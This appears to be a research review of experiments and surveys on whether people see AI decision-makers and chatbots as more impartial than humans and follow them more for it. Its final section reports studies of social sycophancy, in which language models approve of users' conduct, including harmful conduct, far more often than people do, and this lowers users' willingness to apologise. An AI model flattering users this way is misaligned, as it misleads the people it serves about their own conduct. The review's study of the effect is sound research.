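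Players chose the algorithm in 63.25% of cases. To test whether they did so for fear of a biased human, Chugunova and Luhan first asked everyone which of two paintings they preferred, because earlier research had found that even such a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour their own group. The players and the human decision-maker learned each other's preferences in only one of the experiment's two versions. In that version, players chose the algorithm in 63.89% of cases, almost exactly the same share, and this hardly varied with whom the human might favour.

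| Share choosing the algorithm or AI | Possible bias helps the participant | Direction unknown, or no group information | Possible bias hurts the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudy and colleagues, four kinds of decision | 37% | 63% | 81% |
| Claudy and colleagues, job interview | 19% | not tested | 41% |
| Chugunova and Luhan, dividing earnings | 63% | 63% | 65% |

The two teams' results conflict less than they appear to in the table. Claudy and colleagues told participants that the human had favourites, or that the industry looked down on them. Chugunova and Luhan gave players only a weak reason to suspect favouritism, since the human gained nothing by it. Their human decision-makers did not in fact favour people who had chosen the same painting as them. People seem to turn to a machine when they have grounds to expect prejudice from a human, and a shared taste in art does not seem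 to give them enough reason to expect it.

The general preference for the algorithm still needs explaining. When nobody knew about the paintings, the human had no stake and could not tell friend from stranger, so impartiality gave the algorithm little or no advantage. A more likely reason is that the algorithm drew on hundreds of people's views, while the human was a single stranger who might have odd ideas about fairness. Chugunova and Luhan suggest that wanting to avoid one person's arbitrary judgment can also count as wanting impartiality. But an honest stranger with odd ideas still has no stake and no favourites, so wanting to avoid him is closer to wanting reliability. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, which is some evidence against the reliability explanation too.

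Players who thought it was easier for humans to be unbiased chose the human more often, but the relationship was weak and significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.1). Players who had earned more than their partner by counting or by solving the puzzle were also more likely to choose the human. They may have hoped that a person would respect their effort and talent, although the researchers found no sign that players worked out which principles of fairness would leave them with fewer tokens.

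After seeing how the tokens had been divided, players rated each decision's fairness and their satisfaction with it on seven-point scales. The human's decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on both measures, after adjusting for each decision's effect on the player's earnings. These differences were small, and the one for fairness was not statistically significant in an alternative analysis that pooled all the ratings. Players cared much more about consistency, and rated divisions that followed no recognisable principle 1.38 points lower for fairness, whoever had made them. The algorithm, which drew its decision for each type of token separately, produced such divisions 13% of the time, compared with 3% for the humans.

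Knowing about the paintings did not affect whether players chose the algorithm, but it lowered their ratings of the decisions by roughly a third of a point for both fairness and satisfaction. So they had noticed that favouritism was possible, and it bothered them. Asking players in a survey only whether they worried about biased decisions would have been a poor way to predict their choices.

### Verdicts people did not want

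*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants. Instead of choosing between an AI and a human, participants received a decision that one of them had supposedly made, and rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was. Choi and Chao averaged these ratings into one score on a seven-point scale, so their measure of perceived fairness is close to a measure of perceived impartiality.

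In the first experiment, 177 students imagined a quarrel with another intern over who deserved the credit for a project and a job offer. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. When the decision went in the participant's favour, the AI and the manager scored about equally. When it went against the participant, the AI scored 0.72 points higher. Among 421 American adults who read a similar story about a bonus, the AI scored 0.53 points higher after a bad result, and again the scores did not differ significantly after a good one.

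Two further experiments concerned a driver who caused an accident while speeding and was then given no penalty, suspended for three months or fired. Here too, participants thought the AI fairer than the manager only after the harshest decision, when they were fired in the scenario. Those who thought the decision-maker fairer were more willing to accept the decision and stay committed to the company. The pattern held among 248 Americans and among 638 people from other countries, mostly in Europe and Africa.

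These results come closer than the choice experiments to the second link in the chain, from belief to deference, because a losing party who accepts a verdict more readily because it came from a machine is showing something like deference. But the evidence for that link is correlational. Choi and Chao randomly assigned the decision-maker but only measured perceived fairness, and people who have resigned themselves to a decision may call it fair for that reason. The stories also leave out whether the decision was right, so a speeding driver who accepts dismissal may be right to do so.

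In one experiment that measured behaviour, 218 students clicked on dots as fast as they could for course credit, and were then told that an AI or a research assistant had found their practice round unsatisfactory. Everyone received this verdict, however well they had done, and had to complete five more rounds before the final one. Students rated the AI as fairer than the assistant, and those who saw the decision-maker as fairer scored better in the final round. Choi and Chao take the final score as a sign of continued engagement. But the students rated fairness after they had finished, so scoring well may have led them to give higher fairness ratings, rather than the reverse.

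The same experiment is relevant to the machine heuristic, the idea that people think machines are objective and exact. The students saw the AI as more objective and less emotional than the assistant, but in the statistical analysis, only the lack of emotion accounted for the link from the AI to perceived fairness and then to the final score. People may therefore hold a narrower belief than the heuristic suggests, namely that a machine cannot dislike anybody. That belief is reasonable for a program that assesses dot-clicking, but it has no bearing on whether the assessment is accurate.

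A warning about AI bias may also weaken this belief a little. In the last experiment, all 1,092 participants lost the dispute over the bonus. Some of those who read about an AI decision also read a paragraph explaining that AI learns from past human decisions and can copy human biases. Choi and Chao conclude that such reminders remove the AI's advantage, but their figures support a weaker claim. Under the coding they describe, each coefficient shows how far one group lies from the average of all three. The AI without the warning was 0.14 points above that average and the AI with the warning 0.01 above, which puts the manager about 0.15 below. The warning therefore cut the AI's lead over the manager from about 0.29 points to about 0.16. The AI with the warning did not differ significantly from either the manager or the AI without the warning, and elsewhere in the paper Choi and Chao say that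 it may fall somewhere between the two.

Becker (2026) reports on research at the Technical University of Munich in which job applicants mostly trusted the animated avatars that interviewed them, but only until the avatars turned them down. This finding is compatible with Choi and Chao's results, though it seems to contradict them, because the Munich study compares an AI before and after a rejection, while Choi and Chao compare an AI with a human after one. In Choi and Chao's first two experiments, losing the dispute lowered the manager's score more (by 1.84 and 2.35 points) than the AI's (by 0.89 and 1.51).

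The applicants in Munich who shared the avatar's gender or skin colour felt most unfairly treated. Perhaps they had expected sympathy from someone like themselves. If so, they were not treating the avatar as an emotionless machine, which would fit Sundar's expectation about human-like interfaces.

### Compared with whom?

People may see machines as impartial largely because they think other people are biased. In the study by Choi and Chao, the AI's score fell when people lost, but by less than the human's. They also cite a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that fits this reading. Among respondents who already regarded racial and ethnic discrimination as a problem in hiring and performance reviews, 54% thought AI would make practices fairer and 13% thought it would make them worse.

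To test the effect of comparison, Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job (University of Exeter, *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, 2026). Everyone answered once about AI systems and once about human recruiters, and a randomly chosen half answered about the AI first.

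People who had just considered human recruiters were less worried about discrimination by AI than people who answered about AI first. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, respondents who had just considered AI were also more worried about human recruiters. Both effects favoured AI, but neither account gives their size, so they may be slight.

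Between the two questions, the respondents learned nothing about any AI system and read no argument that humans are biased. Answering a question about human recruiters was enough to produce the effect. Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI could therefore emphasize human failings without ever showing that a particular system is fair. Claudy and colleagues' slider also drew attention to humans by asking whether a manager or a program was more impartial, so their d of 0.81 was measured under conditions that probably made the program seem more impartial.

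### Chatbots as nonpartisan sources

People who believe hiring software is impartial may not believe the same of chatbots, which answer questions rather than make decisions about people. Politics is an obvious place to check because users have reason to care whether a chatbot takes sides. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics in the preceding four weeks.

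The researchers asked these people whether the replies had seemed left-leaning, right-leaning or "politically neutral or balanced", explained as giving each side a fair hearing. Of those with an opinion, 62% said neutral or balanced and 38% saw a lean. Those who saw a lean split 58% to 42% on its direction, which Luettgau and colleagues treat as even. The 62% figure covers only people who had chosen to ask a chatbot about politics, not chatbot users in general. Anybody who thought chatbots hopelessly partisan would probably not have asked.

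A larger share of respondents, 87%, were confident that the replies were accurate. If the same people answered both questions, at least 25% of them must have found the replies accurate but politically slanted. Users can evidently distinguish accuracy from impartiality, and some rely on a source they consider partial because they think its facts are right. This counts against the idea that perceived impartiality is necessary for deference, though perceived impartiality may still increase deference.

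About half of respondents (47%) said the chatbot had influenced their view of an issue. Luettgau and colleagues report this separately from the answers about neutrality, so the survey does not show whether the people who thought the chatbot neutral were the ones it influenced. Influence isn't necessarily harmful. In a separate experiment by the same team, people who researched political facts with a chatbot learned as much as people who used a search engine.

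For the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Action, Ease & Personalization*, interviewed habitual chatbot users in the United States and India about how they stay informed. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that the interviewees were generally positive about chatbots and negative about the news media, and that few knew much about how either works. The contrast resembles the one in the Exeter experiment, where a source looked neutral beside another that people already thought biased.

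Columbia Journalism Review describes similar interviews at Northwestern University. All 20 participants preferred asking an AI to going directly to a news publisher, and they described AI platforms as less biased, more convenient, and better at delivering comprehensive information efficiently. Hagar, a researcher on the project, said people thought the trade-off was worth it for a quick, condensed answer. Some people may call a chatbot unbiased but use it mainly because it is fast.

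These interviews cannot show how common the belief is. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, the team left out anyone who used chatbots less than once a week or did not follow the news at least somewhat closely, and chose the rest to be as varied as possible, not representative. Because all 53 participants used chatbots regularly, few of them will distrust chatbots.

The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative American campaign group, nevertheless cites the interviews as a sign that users fail to notice the political slant it says it has found in AI. But an interviewee who finds chatbots less biased than newspapers may have noticed a slant and judged it smaller than the newspapers'.

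Some voters want help making a choice rather than a neutral account of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported before the American midterm elections that voters were using AI tools as "nonpartisan researchers", citing a voter named Taylor who consulted Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude linked to voter guides and described each race in detail. Taylor was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral race and wanted to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city councillor. A good adviser has to take such an aim as given, so the advice was nonpartisan only in the sense that a Pratt supporter might have received equally useful help.

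A team that includes Stanford University researchers built a chatbot meant to be neutral. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, its answers drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopaedia of American elections. In a preregistered experiment during the 2024 campaign, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas either used the chatbot or looked up information in any source they preferred. Chatbot users rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they also reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards supporters of the other party, and they chose candidates who more closely matched their own policy preferences.

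The better match between preferences and candidates suggests that following the guide helped voters. Their belief that it was unbiased may also have been correct, since the team had chosen its sources to avoid bias. But the experiment does not show that this belief caused any of the benefits, because everyone with the guide had the same version and no group used it under a partisan label. Accurate, well-organised information might have helped just as much if voters had thought the guide leaned slightly to one side.

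Opinion was more guarded in the same project's national survey. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that many American adults were open to using AI for voter information but that worries about accuracy and bias persisted. Survey respondents may have sounded more doubtful because they were asked about AI in general rather than about a particular guide they had just used.

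### Is the belief fading?

Pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question about neutrality over several years to show that belief in machines' impartiality is fading. The British survey gives a figure for 2024, but only for people who had asked a chatbot about politics, so it could not be compared with a later poll of the general public. Accusations of bias from groups such as the Media Research Center may be changing some people's minds, but a single poll could not show what people would have thought without them.

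Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll that bears on whether neutrality earns trust. The firm Change Research asked 1,892 people whether political information from AI or from the candidates themselves was more accurate. Although candidates have as large a stake in the matter as anyone, and Americans have little trust in elected officials, 36% thought the candidates' information more trustworthy. Only 14% preferred the AI's, and half chose neither. Some respondents may have reasoned that a candidate at least knows her own positions, which is a judgment about knowledge rather than impartiality.

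Survey answers are also a weak guide to what people do. Luettgau and colleagues note that surveys regularly find low public trust in AI, yet their own survey found that people commonly use chatbots for political questions. People may distrust AI in general but trust the chatbot they use, or they may use it for convenience and discount what it tells them. Doubts about bias do appear to have some effect when they concern the system a person is talking to. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who were warned of such bias found the chatbot less persuasive.

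## Experiments that change how neutral an AI source seems

Surveys and choice experiments suggest that many people think machines are more impartial than humans, but they don't show that this belief gives an AI more influence. To test this, researchers have to change how neutral an AI seems and measure how far people move towards its view. Some studies use the source-label design of the advice-taking experiments, in which only the stated source varies. The others use a warning design, in which everyone knows that the source is an AI, but some participants first read that it is biased.

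Labeling advice as coming from an AI changes several beliefs about the source at once, and the effects of those beliefs can cancel out. If the label adds two points of persuasion because the source seems neutral and removes two because it seems to lack judgment, the experimenter will find no difference even though neutrality mattered. Warning participants that a chatbot is slanted is more selective, because the source stays the same and only its reputation changes. But participants who read the warning may also conclude that the chatbot gets facts wrong.

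### Measuring neutrality and manipulating it

Researchers who use labels often try to separate these beliefs with a mediation analysis. They ask participants how neutral the source seemed, then estimate how much the label changes that rating (a) and how much the outcome differs between people who got the same label but rated the source one point apart (b). The product a × b is supposedly the part of the label's effect on the outcome that is due to the change in perceived neutrality.

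Random assignment lets an experiment estimate the causal effect of the source on perceived neutrality (a), but not the effect of perceived neutrality on persuasion (b). The experiment doesn't randomize how neutral participants find the source, so b is a correlation with several possible causes. People whom the message persuaded may rate its source more favorably afterwards, and people who like technology may both rate an AI as neutral and accept its arguments.

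In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants debated either a person or GPT-4 and then guessed which it had been. When they believed they had faced an AI, the odds that they had moved towards their opponent's position were 37.4% higher. The paper stresses that this is only a correlation. Believing that the opponent was an AI may have made people more open to persuasion, or changing their minds may have affected their guesses.

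The remedy is to change the belief directly, as Choi and Chao did by telling some participants about AI's biases. But they measured reactions to a decision, and research on advice and persuasion has mostly relied on labels.

### Openness to opposing arguments

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports the label experiments most favourable to the hypothesis. Tormala told Stanford University (2025) that the researchers had expected AI to do well because "people believe AI has no persuasive intent, is not inherently biased", and has a great deal of information. In four preregistered studies with just over 2,000 participants, everyone read a message that contradicted their own position on a divisive issue, and only the stated source differed.

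The first two studies used a message about universal healthcare. Participants believed it came either from ChatGPT or from a human, who was another participant in one study and an expert on the topic in the other.

| Average rating of the source | ChatGPT (first study) | Another participant | ChatGPT (second study) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
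| Trying to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

People saw ChatGPT as less biased than either the expert or the ordinary participant. ChatGPT's bias rating was almost the same in both studies, but the expert's was higher than the ordinary participant's. This suggests that much of ChatGPT's advantage over the expert came from suspicion of the expert, since someone who knows a lot about healthcare and argues for one policy can easily look like a campaigner. The comparison is loose, however, because the two studies used separate samples.

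The other two studies measured how people responded to the message. In one, 529 people read a message about vaccination attributed to either Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, or a social media influencer. In the other, 665 people read a message about gun control attributed to either PaLM 2, another Google model, or an advocacy group. Participants who thought an AI had written the message felt more receptive to the opposing position and were more willing to share the message. In the gun-control study, they also felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side, rating them 40.5 on a "feeling thermometer", compared with 36.0 when the message was attributed to the advocacy group.

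These results only partly support the hypothesis. An advocacy group exists to persuade and an influencer may be paid to, so almost any other source would look disinterested by comparison. The AI label also made the source seem better informed, and in the first study that difference (0.86) was larger than the difference in bias (0.50). Lu and colleagues attribute the greater receptiveness in the vaccination study to all three perceptions, but they measured these perceptions and did not vary them one at a time. Finally, people can feel open to an argument without accepting it, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence that the AI label changed attitudes as preliminary.

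### Warning people that ChatGPT favours the other party

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison kept the source the same and attacked its neutrality. Their experiment included 2,144 Americans and ran between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Participants first chose between paired statements on six economic topics. One statement in each pair reflected the consensus among orthodox academic economists, and the other was a common misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. In the initial pool, 93% held at least one misconception with at least moderate conviction.

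Each participant then discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could, but not to fabricate evidence. What participants saw just before the conversation depended on a random draw between four groups:

- The control group saw a waiting screen.
- The second group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".
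- The third group read a light partisan warning. Republicans learned that models like ChatGPT train on a lot of left-leaning material, and Democrats that they train on a lot of right-leaning material, which could lead to subtle biases against their own side.
- The fourth group read a heavy version, which added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

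The facts about Altman were all true, and both photographs were real. The researchers measured agreement with the misconception before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The heavy warning reduced belief change by 0.34 points, or 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the light one reduced it by 23% (9% to 35%). The facts about Altman added only 0.07 points to the effect. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 22.1% gave it up entirely after the heavy warning, compared with 34.4% of the control group.

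People who read that ChatGPT was slanted against their party, and that its maker backed their opponents, still changed their views 72% as much as people who read nothing. Unless many participants ignored the warning, belief in ChatGPT's neutrality can't have been the main reason the control group changed their minds. Some may have ignored it, since only 76% to 80% correctly recalled which bias, if any, they had read about. But the warnings raised the share of both Democrats and Republicans who thought ChatGPT was biased against their party.

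The transcripts give some idea of how the warning worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts, drawn from 2,010 conversations, and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. Participants who had read the heavy warning wrote more and argued more than the control group. There was little sign that they were more dismissive, though the researchers measured dismissiveness less reliably. The extra arguing is what one would expect if people are less wary of a chatbot that seems neutral.

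Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the even-handed notice did, so it mattered which side the chatbot was supposed to favour. If the warnings had worked only by reminding people that AI is unreliable, the notice should have worked as well as they did.

Every participant who saw a partisan warning read that ChatGPT favoured the *opposing* party. People may like a chatbot that leans towards their own party, even though it isn't neutral either. The experiment therefore shows that people resist an AI they see as an opponent, but leaves open whether they would follow a neutral AI more readily than one that favours their own party.

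ChatGPT argued for the consensus view, so its greater influence on participants who had not been warned that it was biased was good for them by the economists' standard. Participants who had been warned kept more of their misconceptions. The warnings would have protected them if ChatGPT had argued for the misconceptions, but the experiment did not test that.

### A general warning about AI

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a warning against misleading text. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, most participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners end up benefiting everyone. ChatGPT wrote the text for both experiments, and the text in the second included invented experts and statistics. Some participants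 first read a warning that AI systems can reflect human biases and make things up.

The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. In the second experiment, where the passage was longer and gave more examples, the reduction in influence was small and narrowly missed significance (d = 0.25, p = 0.071), so a modest effect is possible. Participants seem to have believed the general point about AI without applying it to the article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants may have known too little economics to find the flaws.

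Partisans who read that a chatbot favours their opponents knew what slant to look for and could draw on counterarguments they had heard before, while participants who read that AI makes mistakes did not know which claims to doubt. This may help explain the difference from the ChatGPT experiment, although the two studies also differ in format and in whether the text was true.

Spearing and colleagues also told some participants that "Alex Kennedy" had written the article and others that ChatGPT had. The article influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not significant in either experiment. If readers generally follow AI more because they think it has no agenda, the article should have had more influence under ChatGPT's byline than under an unknown human author's.

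### Label experiments in which AI had no advantage

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected an AI label to help, but it had the opposite effect. They recruited American and British adults with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Two groups then discussed their theories with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. One group knew they were talking to an AI, while the other believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To keep up the pretence, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. A control group talked to the model about their experiences with the fire department.

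On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human label, while it rose slightly in the control group. Participants who saw the AI label rated their partner as less neutral (d = −0.52) and felt somewhat more strongly that it was imposing its opinions on them. The human label was more effective regardless of which of the three occupations participants had read about.

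The deception may have biased the comparison. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving roughly 180 under the human label. They removed no comparable group from the AI condition, so those who remained under the human label may have been unusually trusting. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If all 87 had stayed and not changed their minds, the average drop under the human label would have been about 9 points, which is still more than 7. However, a difference that small could be due to chance.

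Ballot and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis. The human label raised perceived neutrality by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, which contradicts the assumption that people see an AI as the more neutral party. Each extra point of neutrality went with 5.65 points less confidence in the conspiracy theory. The product of these two figures, about 3.8 points, is roughly two-thirds of the gap between the labels. This is correlational evidence for a link between neutrality and influence. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, so those who resisted the arguments may have called their partner biased for making them.

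An earlier experiment with nearly the same design found no difference between labels. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert", and the researchers also varied whether the model sounded human. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, regardless of label or tone. The researchers conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded people, and that perceived impartiality was not needed.

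Their evidence against a label effect is good but weaker than their Bayes factor suggests. A Bayes factor measures how much better one model predicts the data than another, and theirs was over 500,000 in favour of a model without label or tone. But the competing model included label, tone and all their interactions, so the figure reflects the combined penalty for all these unhelpful terms and can't be read as odds against the label alone. The label was also ambiguous. In the expert group, 45% of people clearly described a human in their closing comments and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding people who had detected the AI did not change the result.

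*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) used more explicit labels. In 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, some that a "policy expert" had written it, and the rest nothing about its author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, the rise was 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger) and 0.11 points larger than with no label (from 1.73 smaller to 1.96 larger).

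Given these intervals, the AI label is unlikely to have added more than 0.8 points to what a human expert would have achieved, so if the hypothesis is right, the effect is probably small. A penalty could be larger. A loss of 28%, as large as the one the heavy warning caused, would be 2.7 points here, which is just inside the interval. Among older participants, the AI label reduced persuasion by 3.13 points compared with the human label.

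*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes another experiment, testing whether people follow ChatGPT because they see it as especially knowledgeable or neutral. All participants talked to ChatGPT about a false or unsupported belief, but some believed their partner was ChatGPT, some a human expert and others a layperson. Describing the partner as an expert increased belief change, but describing it as ChatGPT did not. According to its abstract, the underlying study, *Artificial Influence?*, involved 1,690 Americans.

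| Experiment | Human source on the label | Which source seemed less biased | Which source had more influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Participant, expert, influencer or advocacy group | AI | AI, on openness to the message |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or social worker in training | Human | Human |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | Not reported | No significant difference |
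| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | Not reported | No significant difference |
| Goel | Expert or layperson | Not reported | Expert |
| Spearing and colleagues | Unknown author | Not reported | No significant difference |

None of the experiments whose main outcome was belief change found that people changed their beliefs more when they thought the source was an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a literature survey, likewise describes studies in which an AI label either lowered persuasion or made little difference. In one, participants thought an adviser was less competent after learning that it was an AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

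### Explaining the conflict

Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues because health matters more to people personally, and because opinions of chatbots have worsened. But theories of persuasion disagree about the effect of personal relevance. Some predict that people who care about a topic will concentrate on the arguments and ignore the source, which would shrink any label effect. Ballot and colleagues favour another theory, in which people who care also examine the source more closely. Health as a topic can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues used vaccination and healthcare as topics and found that AI seemed *less* biased.

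Two German experiments help test both suggestions. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed people accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, a topic participants considered fairly unimportant. In February 2024, 1,059 people read the same information from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a human scientist. Participants rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale). So an AI could already seem less objective than a human in early 2024, even on a topic of little personal relevance, though a later decline in chatbots' reputation may have widened the gap.

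The effect of when the data were collected is hard to separate from the other differences between the studies. Lu and colleagues used the names Bard and PaLM 2, which suggests that they collected some of their data in 2023, when fewer people had caught a chatbot inventing things. Ballot and colleagues published three years later. But the two studies also used different human sources, outcomes and participants. The participants in the later study were all hostile to a vaccine that governments and large companies had promoted, and some of them may have seen a chatbot as part of the same establishment. Only repeating the same experiment in different years could show how much opinion has changed.

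The pattern depends more on which human source the AI is compared with. AI seemed less biased than influencers and advocacy groups, which try to persuade people, and less biased than an expert who took a position on universal healthcare. It seemed more biased than a student or a trainee social worker, and less objective than a scientist discussing sunscreen. A human with no obvious side seems able to match or beat an AI on perceived neutrality. This agrees with the surveys and choice experiments, in which people turned to machines mainly when they had reason to expect a human to be prejudiced.

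Partisan politics fits the same account. Many human sources on a divisive issue are, or seem to be, on one side, and an AI may escape suspicion because people haven't yet assigned it to one. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, most of the control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias. A warning that places ChatGPT on the opposing side removes that advantage. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that were not polarising, so their human expert wasn't on a side either and there was no suspicion for the AI label to remove.

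The format may matter too. Lu and colleagues had people read a single message, whereas Ballot and colleagues had a chatbot contradict them for three rounds. It is hard to keep seeing a machine as neutral while it is trying to change your mind. This explanation can't account for the scientist's advantage over ChatAI, since participants in that study only read a chat and weren't argued with.

The machine heuristic may not carry over from Sundar's news-selecting computer to chatbots, which converse, flatter and sometimes make up sources. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, Ballot and colleagues found that those with a stronger machine heuristic thought the chatbot more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their minds more (0.33). These correlations are weak support for the heuristic because the researchers measured it after the debate, with items such as "I trust AI more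 than humans when discussing my beliefs", which anyone the chatbot had just persuaded would be inclined to agree with.

Greussing and colleagues tested Sundar's expectation that a human-like format weakens the heuristic. Participants instead rated a chat that unfolded message by message as more objective than the same content set out as a page of text, whether it came from the chatbot or the scientist. In the same study, ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely related (a standardised coefficient of 0.85) that the two scales may largely capture one general impression. If people don't sharply distinguish an objective source from a good one, studies that only measure perceived objectivity will find that it "explains" trust.

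The results of the label and warning experiments are therefore compatible. An AI label doesn't reliably make a source seem neutral, so swapping labels is a weak and unpredictable way to change perceived neutrality. A partisan warning changes it directly, and in the one experiment that has tried it, the warning reduced the source's influence by about a quarter.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

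The most useful addition would be a group who read that the chatbot favours their *own* side. If people follow an AI because it seems neutral, they should follow it less after a warning that it favours either side. If they only resist opponents, they should follow a chatbot that favours their side at least as much as a neutral one. That result would suggest that people follow a neutral chatbot because it doesn't seem hostile, rather than because they value impartiality.

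Researchers should describe a human adviser in the same three ways, as having no side, being on the participant's side or being on the other side. That would show whether being a machine has an effect of its own once people have the same information about each adviser's stake. Every participant should see the same record of past accuracy, for example 90 correct answers out of 100, so that apparent competence stays fixed. Researchers should ask about neutrality and competence before the advice arrives, because answers given afterwards partly reflect whether people liked the advice. They should also include a subject outside politics, where the stake could be a commission or a sponsor.

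Finally, experiments should include some wrong advice. Most of these experiments used accurate or corrected messages, and the effect of a source cue may depend on whether the message is true. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* reports a study in which disclosing that an AI had written a text made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. An experimenter who tested only true statements would have concluded that disclosure makes readers more cautious.

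Such an experiment would be large but feasible. It would need six groups, one for each combination of three descriptions and two kinds of adviser. With about 536 people per group, as in the ChatGPT experiment, it would need some 3,200 participants, each of whom could receive both right and wrong answers. Detecting whether a reputation for bias reduces reliance on the human and the AI by different amounts would take more participants.

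## One-sided AI advice that users take for objective

A chatbot has no stake in a quarrel between friends, but it favours the user if it tends to approve of whoever is typing. It may also lean towards one political side because of its training or instructions. Users who think such a chatbot is impartial are mistaken, and experiments can test whether this mistake affects their judgment.

### How often chatbots side with the user

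Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model agreed with explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what they call social sycophancy, a model's approval of the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A model can show this approval while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that she did what was right for her.

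The researchers gave 11 models 11,587 prompts. These included 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The other 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Another language model classified the replies, and the score was the share that endorsed the user's action, excluding replies that took no clear position. On the requests for advice, models endorsed the action 48% more than people did, and people endorsed it 39% of the time. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions and 51% of the actions in the Reddit posts.

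The Reddit figure may reflect leniency towards everybody rather than favouritism towards the user. Cheng and colleagues used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design and any lenient model would have scored badly. A test of favouritism would also give the model the other person's account of the same quarrel and count how often it approved of both. The cause may not matter much to the user, who either way hears that she was right when most outsiders thought she was wrong.

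### What flattery does to judgment

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight rounds with a model that either took their side or didn't. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table shows how many points higher or lower these ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

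| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the source label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

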